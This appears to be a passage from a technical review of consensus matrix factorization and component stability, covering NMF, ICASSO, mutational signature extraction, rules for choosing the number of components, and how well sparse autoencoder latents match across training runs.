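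Splits and mergers also tend to occur together because the number of components is fixed. A run that uses two components for one program has one fewer for the rest, so two other programs may have to share a component. The filter is applied to each component separately, so it can keep the dozen or so correct components that would be lost by discarding the whole run.

This reasoning fails if many runs make the same mistake. Two programs that nearly always appear in the same cells could merge in the same proportions in half the runs. The filter would then keep the merged program. If the other runs separated the two programs in different ways, the filter could also discard the correct ones.

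Something similar may have happened with the mutational signatures. An earlier analysis of 21 breast cancer genomes found five signatures, but when Alexandrov and colleagues applied their new procedure to the same genomes, only four were reproducible. The missing signature was quite similar to one of the others and seems to have mostly merged into it. They consider 21 genomes too few for the new procedure to identify the fifth signature accurately. Their method also has safeguards that the earlier analysis lacked, so the result doesn't prove that the fifth signature was false.

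Kotliar and colleagues set τ by eye, using a histogram of the average distances and a plot of the similarities between components. They aimed to cut off the histogram's long tail and leave clean blocks in the plot. Tidy clusters after filtering are therefore partly a result of the threshold, and an analyst who wants to know how well the runs agreed should look at the unfiltered pool.

### A test with known programs

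Kotliar and colleagues used the simulations to compare the consensus programs with the true ones. Each simulated data set had 15,000 cells, with the 13 cell types equally common, and 25,000 genes, of which the activity program involved 1,000. The program was on in 30% of the cells of four types and supplied between 10% and 70% of the expression in each of those cells. About 6% of the cells were doublets. They generated 20 such data sets at each of three noise levels.

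They counted a program as recovered if any component's correlation with it exceeded 0.8. By this measure, consensus NMF recovered both identity and activity programs more often than any other factorization they tested. Consensus also improved on single runs, most for NMF and latent Dirichlet allocation, whose runs had varied most, and less for ICA. This fits the explanation that consensus helps by removing errors that differ from run to run, though it can do little about errors that all runs share.

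Kotliar and colleagues also ran a harder test, which was whether the method finds the right genes. For each program, they ranked genes by how strongly their expression rose with the program's usage, and set the cut-off so that 5% of the genes above it were false discoveries. They then calculated what share of the activity program's genes was above the cut-off, counting only genes whose expression the program at least doubled.

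| Method | Share of the activity program's genes found |
|---|---|
| Consensus NMF | 61% |
| Consensus ICA | 57% |
| Grouping cells by their true labels | 56% |

The last row is meant as an upper limit for methods that sort each cell into one group. Kotliar and colleagues used the true cell types, which no real analysis would have, and put cells with more than 40% activity in a separate group. The cells below 40% stayed with their cell types, so genes from the activity program appeared in the identity programs of those types. Consensus NMF used no labels but did better, because it could divide a cell between two programs.

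Consensus NMF's lead over consensus ICA is only four percentage points, and the data suited NMF. Before random noise and doublets were added, the simulated cells were weighted sums of non-negative programs, as NMF assumes. Kotliar and colleagues also preferred NMF because it was the fastest of the three methods and because its usages can be read as proportions, unlike ICA's, which may be negative.

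The refitted usages were fairly accurate. Kotliar and colleagues counted a cell as active if the activity program made up at least 10% of its usage, which correctly classified 91% of the active cells and 94% of the inactive cells. Because only about 9% of all cells were active, the 6% error rate among inactive cells produced roughly 800 false positives, compared with about 1,260 true positives. Among active cells, the estimated and true usages had a correlation of 0.74. The usages are therefore accurate enough to compare groups of cells but often wrong for individual cells near the cut-off.

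Consensus NMF also represented doublets as mixtures of the two cells' programs. It recovered the identity programs accurately even in a simulation where half of all cells were doublets.

### Rare cell types

The first simulations used equal numbers of every cell type, which made the comparison simpler but also easier. In real tissue, some types are hundreds of times more common than others. At the request of reviewers, Kotliar and colleagues added simulations with 15 cell types in proportions taken from a study of the mouse visual cortex. The most common type made up 21.5% of the cells and the rarest 0.6%, or about 90 cells out of 15,000. Four types each made up less than 1%.

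With the other settings unchanged, consensus NMF found 13 of the 15 identity programs. Consensus ICA and Louvain clustering, a standard way of grouping similar cells, each found 12. The programs they missed belonged to rare cell types. When Kotliar and colleagues made the programs more distinct from one another, both consensus methods found all 15.

They conclude that equal proportions did not distort their comparison of methods, which seems right, since the methods' ranking stayed much the same. The two programs that the consensus method lost, which were real by construction, matter more than the ranking to anyone who wants to know what such a method leaves out.

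A rare program can be lost during factorization or during filtering. NMF minimizes the total error over all cells, and a program present in 90 of them contributes little to that total. A run may reduce the error more by splitting a common program than by giving the rare one a component. If the rare program gets a component in fewer than about 30% of runs, the filter removes it. Louvain clustering has no such filter and also missed rare types, so the filter is probably not the whole explanation.

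Mutational signature analysis has the same difficulty. In simulations with seven signatures and 50 genomes, Alexandrov and colleagues found that a signature responsible for less than 5% of all mutations could be hard to distinguish. In both fields, a real component can be missing from the consensus because it is weak or rare.

Lowering ρ would keep rarer solutions, but also mistakes that recur in a moderate share of runs. Kotliar and colleagues got the same results in their simulations when they changed ρ from 0.35 to 0.3. This suggests that small adjustments matter little, but it doesn't show what would happen at 0.1.

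### Brain organoids and other real data

In the largest demonstration, Kotliar and colleagues ran NMF 500 times with 31 components on the 52,600 brain organoid cells and pooled the 15,500 resulting components. The filter removed 2,489 of them, or 16%. Of the 31 consensus programs, 28 appeared to be identity programs and three activity programs. Two of the activity programs matched separate phases of cell division, as Kotliar and colleagues had expected in growing tissue. The third was an unexpected response to lack of oxygen. The original study had labelled some cells only as mesodermal, and the identity programs divided these into three kinds of skeletal muscle.

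All 500 runs used the same cells, so their agreement could not show whether a program depended on a single organoid. Kotliar and colleagues checked this separately and found that every program occurred in several organoids, with no more than 45% of its total usage coming from any one of them. They also applied consensus NMF to two independent sets of mouse visual cortex cells. A program they had linked to light exposure reappeared in the second set with a correlation of 0.65, and another, which they tentatively link to the secretion of signalling molecules, reappeared with a correlation of 0.36. These correlations are far lower than the filter requires between runs, but they are more informative about biology because the mice, the equipment and the experiment were different.

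A program can recur in every run and still reflect how the data were collected. In pancreas cells from four donors, consensus NMF found several programs for the same cell type that differed by donor. These differences were in the data, so more runs would not have removed them. Kotliar and colleagues recommend correcting for such batch effects beforehand, but warn that the correction may also remove real biological differences.

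Other researchers vary the data between runs. Carmona Lab's *Characterizing intratumor heterogeneity with GeneNMF* describes software that runs NMF separately on each sample, using several different numbers of components, and combines the programs it finds. *Getting Started*, a guide to a related workflow, applies consensus NMF to separate splits of the data, with up to 200 components, and compares the results.

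That is well beyond the range Kotliar and colleagues recommend for their method. They advise against using it on data that need more than 31 components, because large differences between very dissimilar cells obscure the subtle ones. For such data, they suggest first separating the main groups of cells and then analysing each group on its own. Choosing K within the recommended range also requires judgement about how to balance reconstruction error against stability.

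### Counting pairs of samples instead of comparing components

A different, older method has the same name. Brunet, Tamayo and colleagues (2004) used it in *Metagenes and molecular pattern discovery using matrix factorization* to sort tumour samples into types. They ran NMF on the samples' gene activity and assigned each sample to the component with the largest amount in it. They then recorded whether each pair of samples was in the same group.

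Each run gives a table with a row and a column for every sample, where an entry is 1 if the two samples are in the same group and 0 if they are in different groups. Averaging the tables from 20 to 100 runs gives the consensus matrix. If samples 1 and 2 were together in 45 of 50 runs, their entry is 0.9. A stable grouping has entries close to 0 or 1.

Brunet and colleagues tested this on 38 bone marrow samples from patients with two main types of acute leukaemia. With two components, every starting point produced the same grouping, which matched the known types except for two samples that most methods misplace. With three components, the method also largely separated the two subtypes of one type.

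This procedure never compares components, so the groups can be stable when the components are not. Suppose one run returns (1, 0) and (0, 1) and another returns (2, 1) and (1, 2), the two exact solutions from the earlier NMF example. In both runs, a data point contains more of the first component if its first coordinate is larger, and more of the second component if its second coordinate is larger. Apart from ties, the groups are identical and the consensus matrix is perfect, although corresponding components have a cosine similarity of only 0.89.

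Assigning each sample to one group also discards the mixtures that interested Kotliar and colleagues. A cell with 60% muscle program and 40% division program counts only as muscle. The table's size is another obstacle, since it had 1,444 entries for the 38 leukaemia samples but would have nearly 2.8 billion for the organoid cells. Neither drawback matters much for sorting a few dozen tumours.

The name "consensus NMF" can mislead readers because it is also used for grouping samples. The Broad Institute's *Clustering of mRNA expression* (2014), for example, uses it for a division of 1,601 tumour samples into three groups. Stable groups are evidence about which samples belong together, but not about which components would recur.

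### What ICASSO lacks

ICASSO users have to check for themselves how many runs contributed to a cluster. Consensus NMF makes that check automatically, because a component from a single run has no close neighbours and the filter removes it before clustering. However, the final result then omits the rejected components. ICASSO keeps them on the map, where an analyst might notice a small, tight cluster that deserves another look.

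ICASSO also stops once it has chosen its centrotypes. This works for ICA because each estimate's row of unmixing weights gives its signal without using the other components. An NMF component has no such row, so consensus NMF has to refit the usages. Refitting would also help ICASSO users who want to rebuild the data from centrotypes of different runs, whose signals may overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder's latents have their own encoder rows, but training adjusted those rows to work with the rest of one run's dictionary, so a dictionary assembled from several runs may also need a refit.

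## Choosing the number of components by their stability

ICA and NMF require the user to choose the number of components before the first run. Consensus NMF uses that number twice, for the components in each run and for the clusters afterwards. *Independent Component Analysis for Unraveling the Complexity of Cancer Omics Datasets* points out that changing the number changes every component in ICA and NMF. The choice matters little in PCA, because adding a sixth component leaves the first five unchanged.

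Using too few components merges distinct patterns, while using too many splits a pattern or fits noise. Reconstruction error alone can't identify the right number, since the best fit with K + 1 components is never worse than the best fit with K. Agreement between runs provides further evidence. If the data contain five strong patterns and each run has eight components, the three extra components have no clear pattern to fit and will probably differ from run to run. Analysts therefore repeat the decomposition many times at each K in a range, score how well the runs agree, and choose the largest K before agreement falls.

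Very small values of K tend to be stable whatever the data contain, so choosing the most stable K would not work. With a single component, for example, NMF gives practically the same answer on every run.

### Scoring groups of samples

Brunet and colleagues score their consensus matrix, whose entry C̄ᵢⱼ is the share of runs that put samples i and j in the same group. They treat 1 − C̄ᵢⱼ as a distance and build a tree by average linkage. If tᵢⱼ is the height at which samples i and j first join in the tree, the cophenetic correlation is

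ρ = correlation between 1 − C̄ᵢⱼ and tᵢⱼ over all pairs of samples

The cophenetic correlation equals 1 when every run produces the same groups. Suppose that samples 1 and 2 are together in 80% of runs, samples 1 and 3 in the other 20%, and samples 2 and 3 never. The distances are 0.2, 0.8 and 1. The tree joins 1 and 2 at height 0.2 and adds 3 at the average of the other two distances, 0.9. The correlation between the distances (0.2, 0.8, 1) and the tree heights (0.2, 0.9, 0.9) is 0.97, even though a fifth of the runs disagree with the rest. An analyst therefore has to look for quite small drops in the correlation.

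*A flexible R package for nonnegative matrix factorization* reports that Brunet and colleagues suggested choosing the smallest number of components at which the cophenetic correlation coefficient ρ starts to decrease. It also describes a rival rule, which is to choose the number at which the reconstruction error curve bends.

In real data, the correlation can fall more than once as the number of components increases. *A computational approach for the functional classification of the epigenome* applied NMF to thirteen chemical marks along the DNA of human stem cells. The correlation rose at 4 components, dropped quickly, and rose again at 7. Under Brunet's rule, the choice would have been 4. The study chose 7 because the real data became clearly more stable there than random data put through the same procedure. This comparison is a useful addition because it shows how much of the stability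 comes from the method itself.

*Non-Negative Matrix Factorization for the Analysis of Complex Gene Expression Data* raises a different objection to the cophenetic correlation rule. Two components can produce four kinds of sample (neither, only the first, only the second, or both), so the number of groups need not equal the number of components. The cophenetic correlation measures how consistently samples fall into groups, so it is the wrong score for choosing the number of components.

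### Scoring the components

For mutational signatures and gene programs, researchers score the clusters of components directly, using the silhouette. For each component, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A value near 1 means a tight, isolated cluster, and a value near 0 means the neighbouring cluster is about as close to the component as its own cluster is.

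*Uncovering novel mutational signatures by de novo extraction with SigProfilerExtractor* (Islam, Díaz-Gay and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that finds mutational signatures and chooses their number automatically. By default, the program tries every number from 1 to 25, runs NMF 100 times at each on randomly resampled mutation counts, and clusters the resulting signatures. It then chooses a number based on the stability of the clusters and the quality of the reconstruction. *Comprehensive analysis of mutational signatures reveals distinct patterns and molecular processes*, a study of 27 childhood cancers, gives the stability conditions as an average stability of at least 0.80 and no signature below 0.2.

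Other users of the program applied different criteria. *Genomic landscape of adult testicular germ cell tumours* required an average above 0.9, while *Pan-cancer whole-genome comparison of primary and metastatic solid tumours* chose the number of components by hand after inspecting the plots.

A high silhouette threshold can exclude the correct number of components, because the silhouette depends on a cluster's distance from its neighbours as well as its tightness. If the copies of a signature lie 0.02 apart and the nearest other signature is 0.50 away, the silhouette is 0.96. If the nearest other signature is 0.05 away, the silhouette drops to 0.60, even though the copies are just as close together.

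*Unravelling the instability of mutational signatures extraction via archetypal analysis* tested SigProfilerExtractor on simulated tumours with known signatures. In the hardest of its scenarios, stability and correctness moved in opposite directions:

| Simulated tumours | Repetitions that found every signature | Average stability | Lowest stability of a signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
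| 5,000 | 0% | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 80% | 0.81 | 0.36 |

With 500 tumours, the runs all produced nearly the same wrong answer, probably one in which similar signatures had merged. A stability threshold of 0.9 would have accepted that answer and rejected the mostly correct results from 10,000 tumours.

Islam and colleagues' own benchmark is more favourable. They compared their program with 13 others on more than 60,000 synthetic genomes and 20,000 synthetic exomes (the parts of the genome that code for proteins). A signature counted as correct if its cosine similarity to a true one exceeded 0.90. The overall score, F₁, combines the share of reported signatures that are correct with the share of true signatures found:

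F₁ = 2 · correct / (reported + true)

If there are 25 true signatures and a program reports 24, of which 22 are correct, it scores 44/49, or 0.90. On noiseless genomes with at most five signatures, most programs scored above 0.90. With 11 to 21 signatures, only three programs did. With 25 or more, SigProfilerExtractor scored about 0.90 and every other program scored below 0.80.

Islam and colleagues also ran each program that allowed it with the true number of signatures, which separates the choice of K from the factorization. SigProfilerExtractor scored almost the same with its own estimate as with the true number, while several other programs did worse with their own estimates. MutSpec scored about the same either way but still did poorly, so its weakness was probably the factorization. Islam and colleagues developed SigProfilerExtractor, the winning program, and tested it on synthetic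 genomes that had a true number of signatures. Within those limits, the result is good evidence that stability combined with reconstruction can recover such a number.

For consensus NMF, Kotliar and colleagues plot two curves against K. One is the average silhouette, and the other is the reconstruction error of the consensus solution before the filter removes any outliers:

error = ‖X − UV‖, the square root of the summed squared differences between the data and the reconstruction

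They look for a reasonable compromise rather than a fixed cut-off. They also check how much variance each additional principal component explains and whether the programs make biological sense. They warn against automatically choosing the most stable K, which would have been the wrong choice for their simulated data.

The results did not depend heavily on the exact number of components, K. On real data, raising or lowering K by up to four added or removed about one program per step. When K was above the chosen value, every original program still had a counterpart with a correlation above 0.7.

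### Two rules for gene-expression ICA

Kairov, Cantini and colleagues (2017), in *Determining the optimal number of independent components for reproducible transcriptomic data analysis*, developed a rule for ICA of tumours' gene activity. They call the chosen number the maximally stable transcriptome dimension, or MSTD. For every number of components M from 2 to 100, they run ICA 100 times, cluster the results with ICASSO, and rank the clusters by quality index. The average for the k best clusters is

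S_M(k) = (I₁ + I₂ + … + I_k) / k, where I₁ is the highest index

As M grows, many clusters with an index between 0.2 and 0.4 appear at the bottom of the ranking. Kairov and colleagues plot all the rankings together and divide the points between two straight lines, much as k-means divides points between centres. One line follows the steady decline of the index in the rankings with few components, and the other follows the unstable clusters. The MSTD is the rank at which the lines cross.

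For METABRIC, the largest of their breast cancer data sets, the lines crossed at 29 components. Kairov and colleagues then looked for signals that earlier studies had found in other tumours. With fewer than 29 components, ICA could miss the signal for cell division, but with more, up to 100, it found one clear match. A signal for inflammation appeared reliably only with more than 38 components, so an analysis that used the MSTD could miss it.

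A general immune signal, by contrast, had a match in decompositions with 4 or more components, but from about 30 components it matched several, which could be linked to more specific immune signals. The larger decompositions had split one broad pattern into several narrower ones, and neither description is clearly wrong.

Kairov and colleagues conclude that computing far too few components is worse than computing many. The average stability index of the ten best clusters hardly depended on M, so extra components did little harm to the reliable ones. Components ranked within the MSTD were also more likely to reappear in independent data sets, which supports ranking components by stability even when stability doesn't determine how many to compute.

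The second rule, OptICA, comes from McConn, Lamoureux and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal dimensionality selection for independent component analysis of transcriptomic data*. It looks at what the components contain as well as how often they recur. *The iModulon framework* summarizes it as choosing the largest number of components that yields few single-gene components. Such a component describes hardly more than one gene's activity, which suggests that the decomposition has become too fine. *Bacterial stress rewires diatom chronobiology and ecosystem function* counts a component as single-gene if its largest weight is more than twice the next:

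|w₁| > 2 · |w₂|

*Pan-Genome Analysis of Transcriptional Regulation in Six Salmonella enterica Serovar Typhimurium Strains* tried between 5 and 380 components, with 100 runs at each setting. At each setting, it counted the single-gene components and the components that correlated above 0.7 with one found at the largest setting. Comparing these counts shows whether increasing the number of components still adds useful ones or mostly adds single-gene ones.

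OptICA also differs from ICASSO and consensus NMF in clustering components with DBSCAN, which forms clusters where points are dense and leaves isolated points out. The Salmonella study set the distance to 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between two components, and required about 50 components within 0.1 of each other to start a cluster. With 100 runs, a component therefore has to recur in roughly half of them. The analyst sets this threshold, and the number of clusters follows from it.

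### One recording, several answers

Even after the runs are finished, the number of clusters can remain open. In their brain recording, with 300 estimates from 15 runs, Himberg and Hyvärinen tried five published indices for choosing it:

| Index | Best number of clusters |
|---|---|
| R-index | 9, with a second minimum at 13 |
| First Dunn-like index | 12 |
| Second Dunn-like index | 21 |
| Dunn's original index and one more variant | 2 in every experiment |

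Dunn's original index divides the smallest distance between two clusters by the largest diameter of any cluster. One stray estimate can change either number, so the index is fragile on noisy data. The other indices also disagreed, so ICASSO lets the user choose the number of clusters, starting from the number of dimensions, here 20.

The disagreement mattered less for the reliable components than it appears to in the table. Going from 20 clusters to 13 left the 11 best clusters unchanged and merged the other nine into two. An analyst interested only in the eye movements, heartbeat or digital watch would have found the same components with either number.

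### Dictionaries without a correct size

Researchers also choose the number of latents in an SAE before training, but they usually base it on the available compute and the desired reconstruction quality. Training a dictionary of 16,384 latents does not require assuming that the activations contain exactly that many features.

Wider dictionaries often show feature splitting, in which several specific latents replace one broad latent, as happened with the immune signal. In NMF, splitting one program in two usually counts as an error. In an SAE it can be an advantage, because SAEs are trained to represent each input with few active latents. A dictionary with separate latents for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" may need all three to represent Einstein. If it also has an "Einstein" latent, it needs only that one, and a TopK SAE can use the other two active latents for something else.

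In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different widths. The wider ones contained some genuinely new latents, so the smaller ones were incomplete. To test whether a wide dictionary's latents were indivisible, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of the first. The meta-SAE expresses each decoder vector as a sum of a small number of more basic vectors. The "Einstein" latent decomposed into the three parts in the example above, and many latents decomposed into combinations of latents from a smaller SAE.

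A narrow dictionary thus misses features, while a wide one contains combinations of features. Leask and colleagues suggest either using other methods to find basic units or choosing a width to suit the task. Both suggestions are sensible, but neither provides a target number of components for a consensus procedure.

Stability might provide one. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained TopK SAEs repeatedly at three widths. They estimated each latent's reappearance probability, the chance that a new run contains a latent whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.7. The table gives the share of stable latents, those with a reappearance probability of at least 95%, for four of the nine layers they tested.

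| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 34% | 36% | 39% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 45% | 44% | 43% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51% | 57% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68% | 63% | 51% |

Choosing the width with the largest stable share would select the widest dictionary in the first row, the middle one in the third, and the narrowest in the other two. EleutherAI, an open research group, compared runs and found that larger SAEs had larger fractions of latents without a counterpart. The first row does not follow this pattern.

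The absolute number of stable latents is even less useful as a stopping rule, because reproducible latents show no sign of running out at these widths. In GPT-2's layer 7, the stable share hardly changes as the width quadruples, so the number of stable latents grows from about 7,300 to 28,300. In Gemma's layer 18, the share falls, but the number still grows from about 11,200 to 33,400.

### A pool that keeps growing

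Adding runs at a fixed width does not produce a natural number of components either. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents across runs, adding a latent only if it matched nothing already in the pool. Their results for layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents per run, allow a rough estimate of how fast such a pool grows.

The average reappearance probability there was about 0.75, so about a quarter of a second run's latents, some 4,100, have no match in the first. Later additions come increasingly from latents that rarely recur. A latent with reappearance probability p is missing from all n − 1 earlier runs with probability

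(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

About 8% of the latents in this layer, or 1,300 per run, had a probability of at most 0.05. The formula gives each of these at least a 0.63 chance of being new at the tenth run, so that run would add more than 800 new latents from this group. From the third run onwards, the next table counts only this group, and it ignores near-duplicates within a run.

| Runs merged | Estimated size of the pool |
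|---|---|
| 1 | 16,400 |
| 2 | 20,500 |
| 5 | 23,900 |
| 10 | 28,400 |
| 20 | 34,700 |

These estimates are probably low because less extreme latents also contribute. Growth would eventually stop if every latent had a reasonable chance of recurring, but many have almost no chance. Such latents made up most of the 16,384 least recurrent latents that Gerasimov and colleagues selected from a pool of 96 runs. Geometry imposes no practical limit either, since a 768-dimensional space has room for more than 10¹⁰⁰ directions with pairwise cosine similarities below 0.7.

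Consensus NMF sets the number of clusters to the number of components in each run, which cannot work on such a pool. After ten runs, k-means would have to group about 28,000 distinct latents into 16,384 clusters, and many of the resulting medians would be blends that no run had found. Using 28,000 clusters would only work until the next run added more latents. Most of the additional clusters would also contain a single latent, so their number would mainly reflect how many SAEs the researcher trained.

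Filtering out rare latents first would remove most of those single-member clusters, but feature splitting would still distort the count. Suppose 60% of runs have one broad latent with decoder vector u, and the other 40% split it into two narrower latents that point along u + 0.75v and u + 0.75w, where u, v and w are perpendicular vectors of length one. Each narrower latent has a cosine similarity of 0.80 to the broad latent, but their similarity to each other is only 0.64. At a threshold of 0.7, both match the broad latent but not each other. All three latents pass a filter that requires recurrence in 30% of runs, though no run contains more than two of them.

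With a recurrence threshold like OptICA's, the researcher chooses how often a latent must recur instead of fixing the number of clusters in advance, and the number of consensus latents follows from that choice. Nearly all the recurrent latents appear within a few runs, while the whole pool takes longer to stop growing. A latent with a reappearance probability of 0.95 has a 99.75% chance of appearing in at least one of two new runs, and further runs mainly improve the estimate of how often it recurs.

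## Matching latents across sparse autoencoder runs

The number of latents that recur across runs depends on the criterion for matching them. ICASSO correlates the signals that two components produce on the data. Most SAE studies instead compare decoder vectors, which requires only the trained weights. For an SAE, the two methods can give different results because a latent's decoder vector does not determine when the latent fires.

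### Decoder vectors, encoder rows and codes

A latent's decoder vector resembles a column of the mixing matrix in ICA, and its encoder row resembles a row of the unmixing matrix. Its code, meaning its activations over many tokens (the words and word pieces that a language model reads), resembles an ICA component's signal.

In ICA with as many components as dimensions, the unmixing matrix is the inverse of the mixing matrix, so two runs with the same mixing matrix also have the same signals. An SAE, however, learns its encoder and decoder as separate matrices. *Aligned Training* (2026) gives this separation as one reason runs differ, and reports that decoder vectors agree better across runs when training ties each vector to its encoder row.

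Two latents can share a decoder vector but fire on different text. Suppose two latents have identical decoder vectors, and their activations over four tokens are (2, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 2). The cosine similarity between their decoder vectors is 1, but the cosine similarity between their activations is 0.

Conversely, latents from two runs can fire on the same word but have dissimilar decoder vectors. Suppose the activation vector for the word "Tokyo" is (2, 1). One run has a single latent for the word, with decoder vector (0.89, 0.45). Another run has a "Japan" latent with decoder vector (1, 0), which also fires on "Tokyo", and a "Tokyo" latent that adds the remaining (0, 1). The decoder cosine between the two "Tokyo" latents is only 0.45.

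Comparing encoder rows can miss matches because quite different rows can produce almost the same activations, which is why ICASSO compares signals. Comparing codes avoids this problem, but it requires running both SAEs on a large sample of text. Codes also depend on the rest of the dictionary. In a TopK SAE, a latent fires only if it is among the k strongest, so two latents with identical weights can have different codes if the other latents in their SAEs differ.

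Studies also differ in whether they keep the sign of the cosine similarity between decoder vectors. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) and *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) both use its absolute value. Gerasimov and colleagues keep the sign, which stops a standard SAE's latent from matching one whose decoder vector points in the opposite direction.

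### One partner each, or the nearest neighbour

After choosing a similarity measure, a researcher has to pair up the latents. The simplest rule, nearest-neighbour matching, pairs each latent in run A with the most similar latent in run B, so several latents in A can have the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

The nearest-neighbour rule and the Hungarian algorithm give different matches when one run splits a latent that the other keeps whole. Suppose run A has two narrow latents, each with a cosine of 0.80 to the same broad latent in run B. At a threshold of 0.7, the nearest-neighbour rule matches both narrow latents to the broad one. The Hungarian algorithm can pair only one of them with it, so the other is paired with a leftover latent that may be unrelated. The nearest-neighbour count also depends on the direction of comparison,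 since run A has two matched latents here and run B has one.

Both narrow latents should be matched if the aim is to find out whether run B contains anything like a given latent. One-to-one matching is better suited to producing a list of components without duplicates. Both rules need a threshold, because they return a partner even for a latent that has no real counterpart.

The choice between nearest-neighbour and Hungarian matching has made little difference to the measured agreement. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried both, 98% of the latents matched by either method were matched by both. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) also found almost the same share of matches with each method. The Hungarian algorithm is much slower, since its running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. Song and colleagues needed a few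 hours to match two dictionaries of 65,536 latents.

How a study summarizes the matches matters more. Many studies report the average cosine similarity between each latent and its best match. An average of 0.75 could mean that every latent has a mediocre match at 0.75, or that three quarters have an excellent match at 0.95 and the rest have a very poor one at 0.15. A consensus procedure would work well in the second case and poorly in the first. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* therefore reports the average, the share of latents above 0.7, and a stricter share that also takes the encoder into account.

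### How much runs agree

Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder vectors. They count a latent as shared only if both matchings pair it with the same latent in the other run and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

In TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on the output of one layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of the latents in one run had a counterpart in another. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. The matched pairs fell into two groups by cosine similarity, one of close counterparts and one of largely unrelated latents. In the Pythia SAEs, pairs on which both matchings agreed had an average cosine similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.33 for the others.

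Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. With eight other runs to search, about 35% of the latents in a run still had no counterpart anywhere. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in each new run, the share missing from all eight would be

0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013, or about 1%

The gap between 1% and 35% means that latents differ greatly in how likely they are to recur, from those found in nearly every run to those that may never appear again.

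Gerasimov and colleagues measured this likelihood for individual latents. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. They chose one run as the anchor and estimated each latent's reappearance probability as the share of the other 95 runs that contained a match, using the usual decoder cosine threshold of 0.7. A stable latent has a match in at least 91 of the 95 runs, and an unstable one in at most four. The distribution had a large peak near 1 and a smaller one near 0, with few latents near the average of about 0.75.

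The average of 0.75 doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose's 42%. Gerasimov and colleagues require agreement only between decoder vectors, and they used a different model and half as many latents.

They also compared several types of SAE on the same layer with the same number of latents. BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets activations below it to zero.

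| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |
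| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 4% |

The most stable SAEs reconstruct the activations least well, but differences in reconstruction don't fully explain differences in stability. A JumpReLU SAE with 93 active latents explains as much variance as a TopK SAE with 80, yet it has more stable latents and far fewer unstable ones.

Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs. Song and colleagues found the reverse on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They averaged the absolute cosine similarity between latents paired by the Hungarian algorithm, and TopK SAEs scored about 0.80, higher than ReLU SAEs. Their ReLU SAEs may have scored lower because many latents rarely fired and matched poorly, which pulls down an average over all latents. They also chose the settings for each type that gave the highest agreement, and the two studies used different amounts of training data.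 It is unclear which of these differences reversed the order, so when planning a consensus dictionary, measuring agreement for the type of SAE at hand is safer than relying on a published ranking.

Matched latents with more similar decoder vectors also tend to have more similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each latent and rate the similarity of matched latents' explanations from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58, 4.1 for pairs between 0.34 and 0.58, and 1.7 for pairs below 0.11. The model rated only 20 pairs per group, and the top group covers too wide a range of cosines to show whether 0.7 is a better cut-off than 0.6 or 0.9.

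The usual cosine threshold of 0.7 is lenient compared with older methods. Consensus NMF required a similarity of at least 0.995 in the brain organoids. When two vectors have a cosine of 0.7, one accounts for only 0.7² = 49% of the other's squared length. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the share of stable latents fell and the share of unstable ones rose for every type of SAE, but the order of the types stayed the same.

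Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, measured agreement between runs that received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. In ICASSO's terms, this tests only part of algorithmic reliability, since the order of the training data is also a random choice. Agreement would probably be lower if each run had its own sample of text, as in ICASSO's bootstrap mode. A consensus dictionary built from runs on the same data could therefore contain latents that depend on that particular sample.

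### What chance would produce

Even unrelated dictionaries agree a little, because each latent gets the best match out of thousands of candidates. The cosine between two random unit vectors in d dimensions is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. With F candidates, the best cosine is about

√(2 ln F / d)

For F = 16,384 and d = 768, the formula gives 0.16. This slightly overestimates the average best cosine, which is closer to 0.14. Doubling the dictionary size barely changes the result, because F appears only inside a logarithm. The dimension matters more, and reducing d to 128 raises the result to 0.39.

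The probability that two random vectors in 768 dimensions reach the threshold of 0.7 is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so even billions of comparisons would practically never produce a match by chance.

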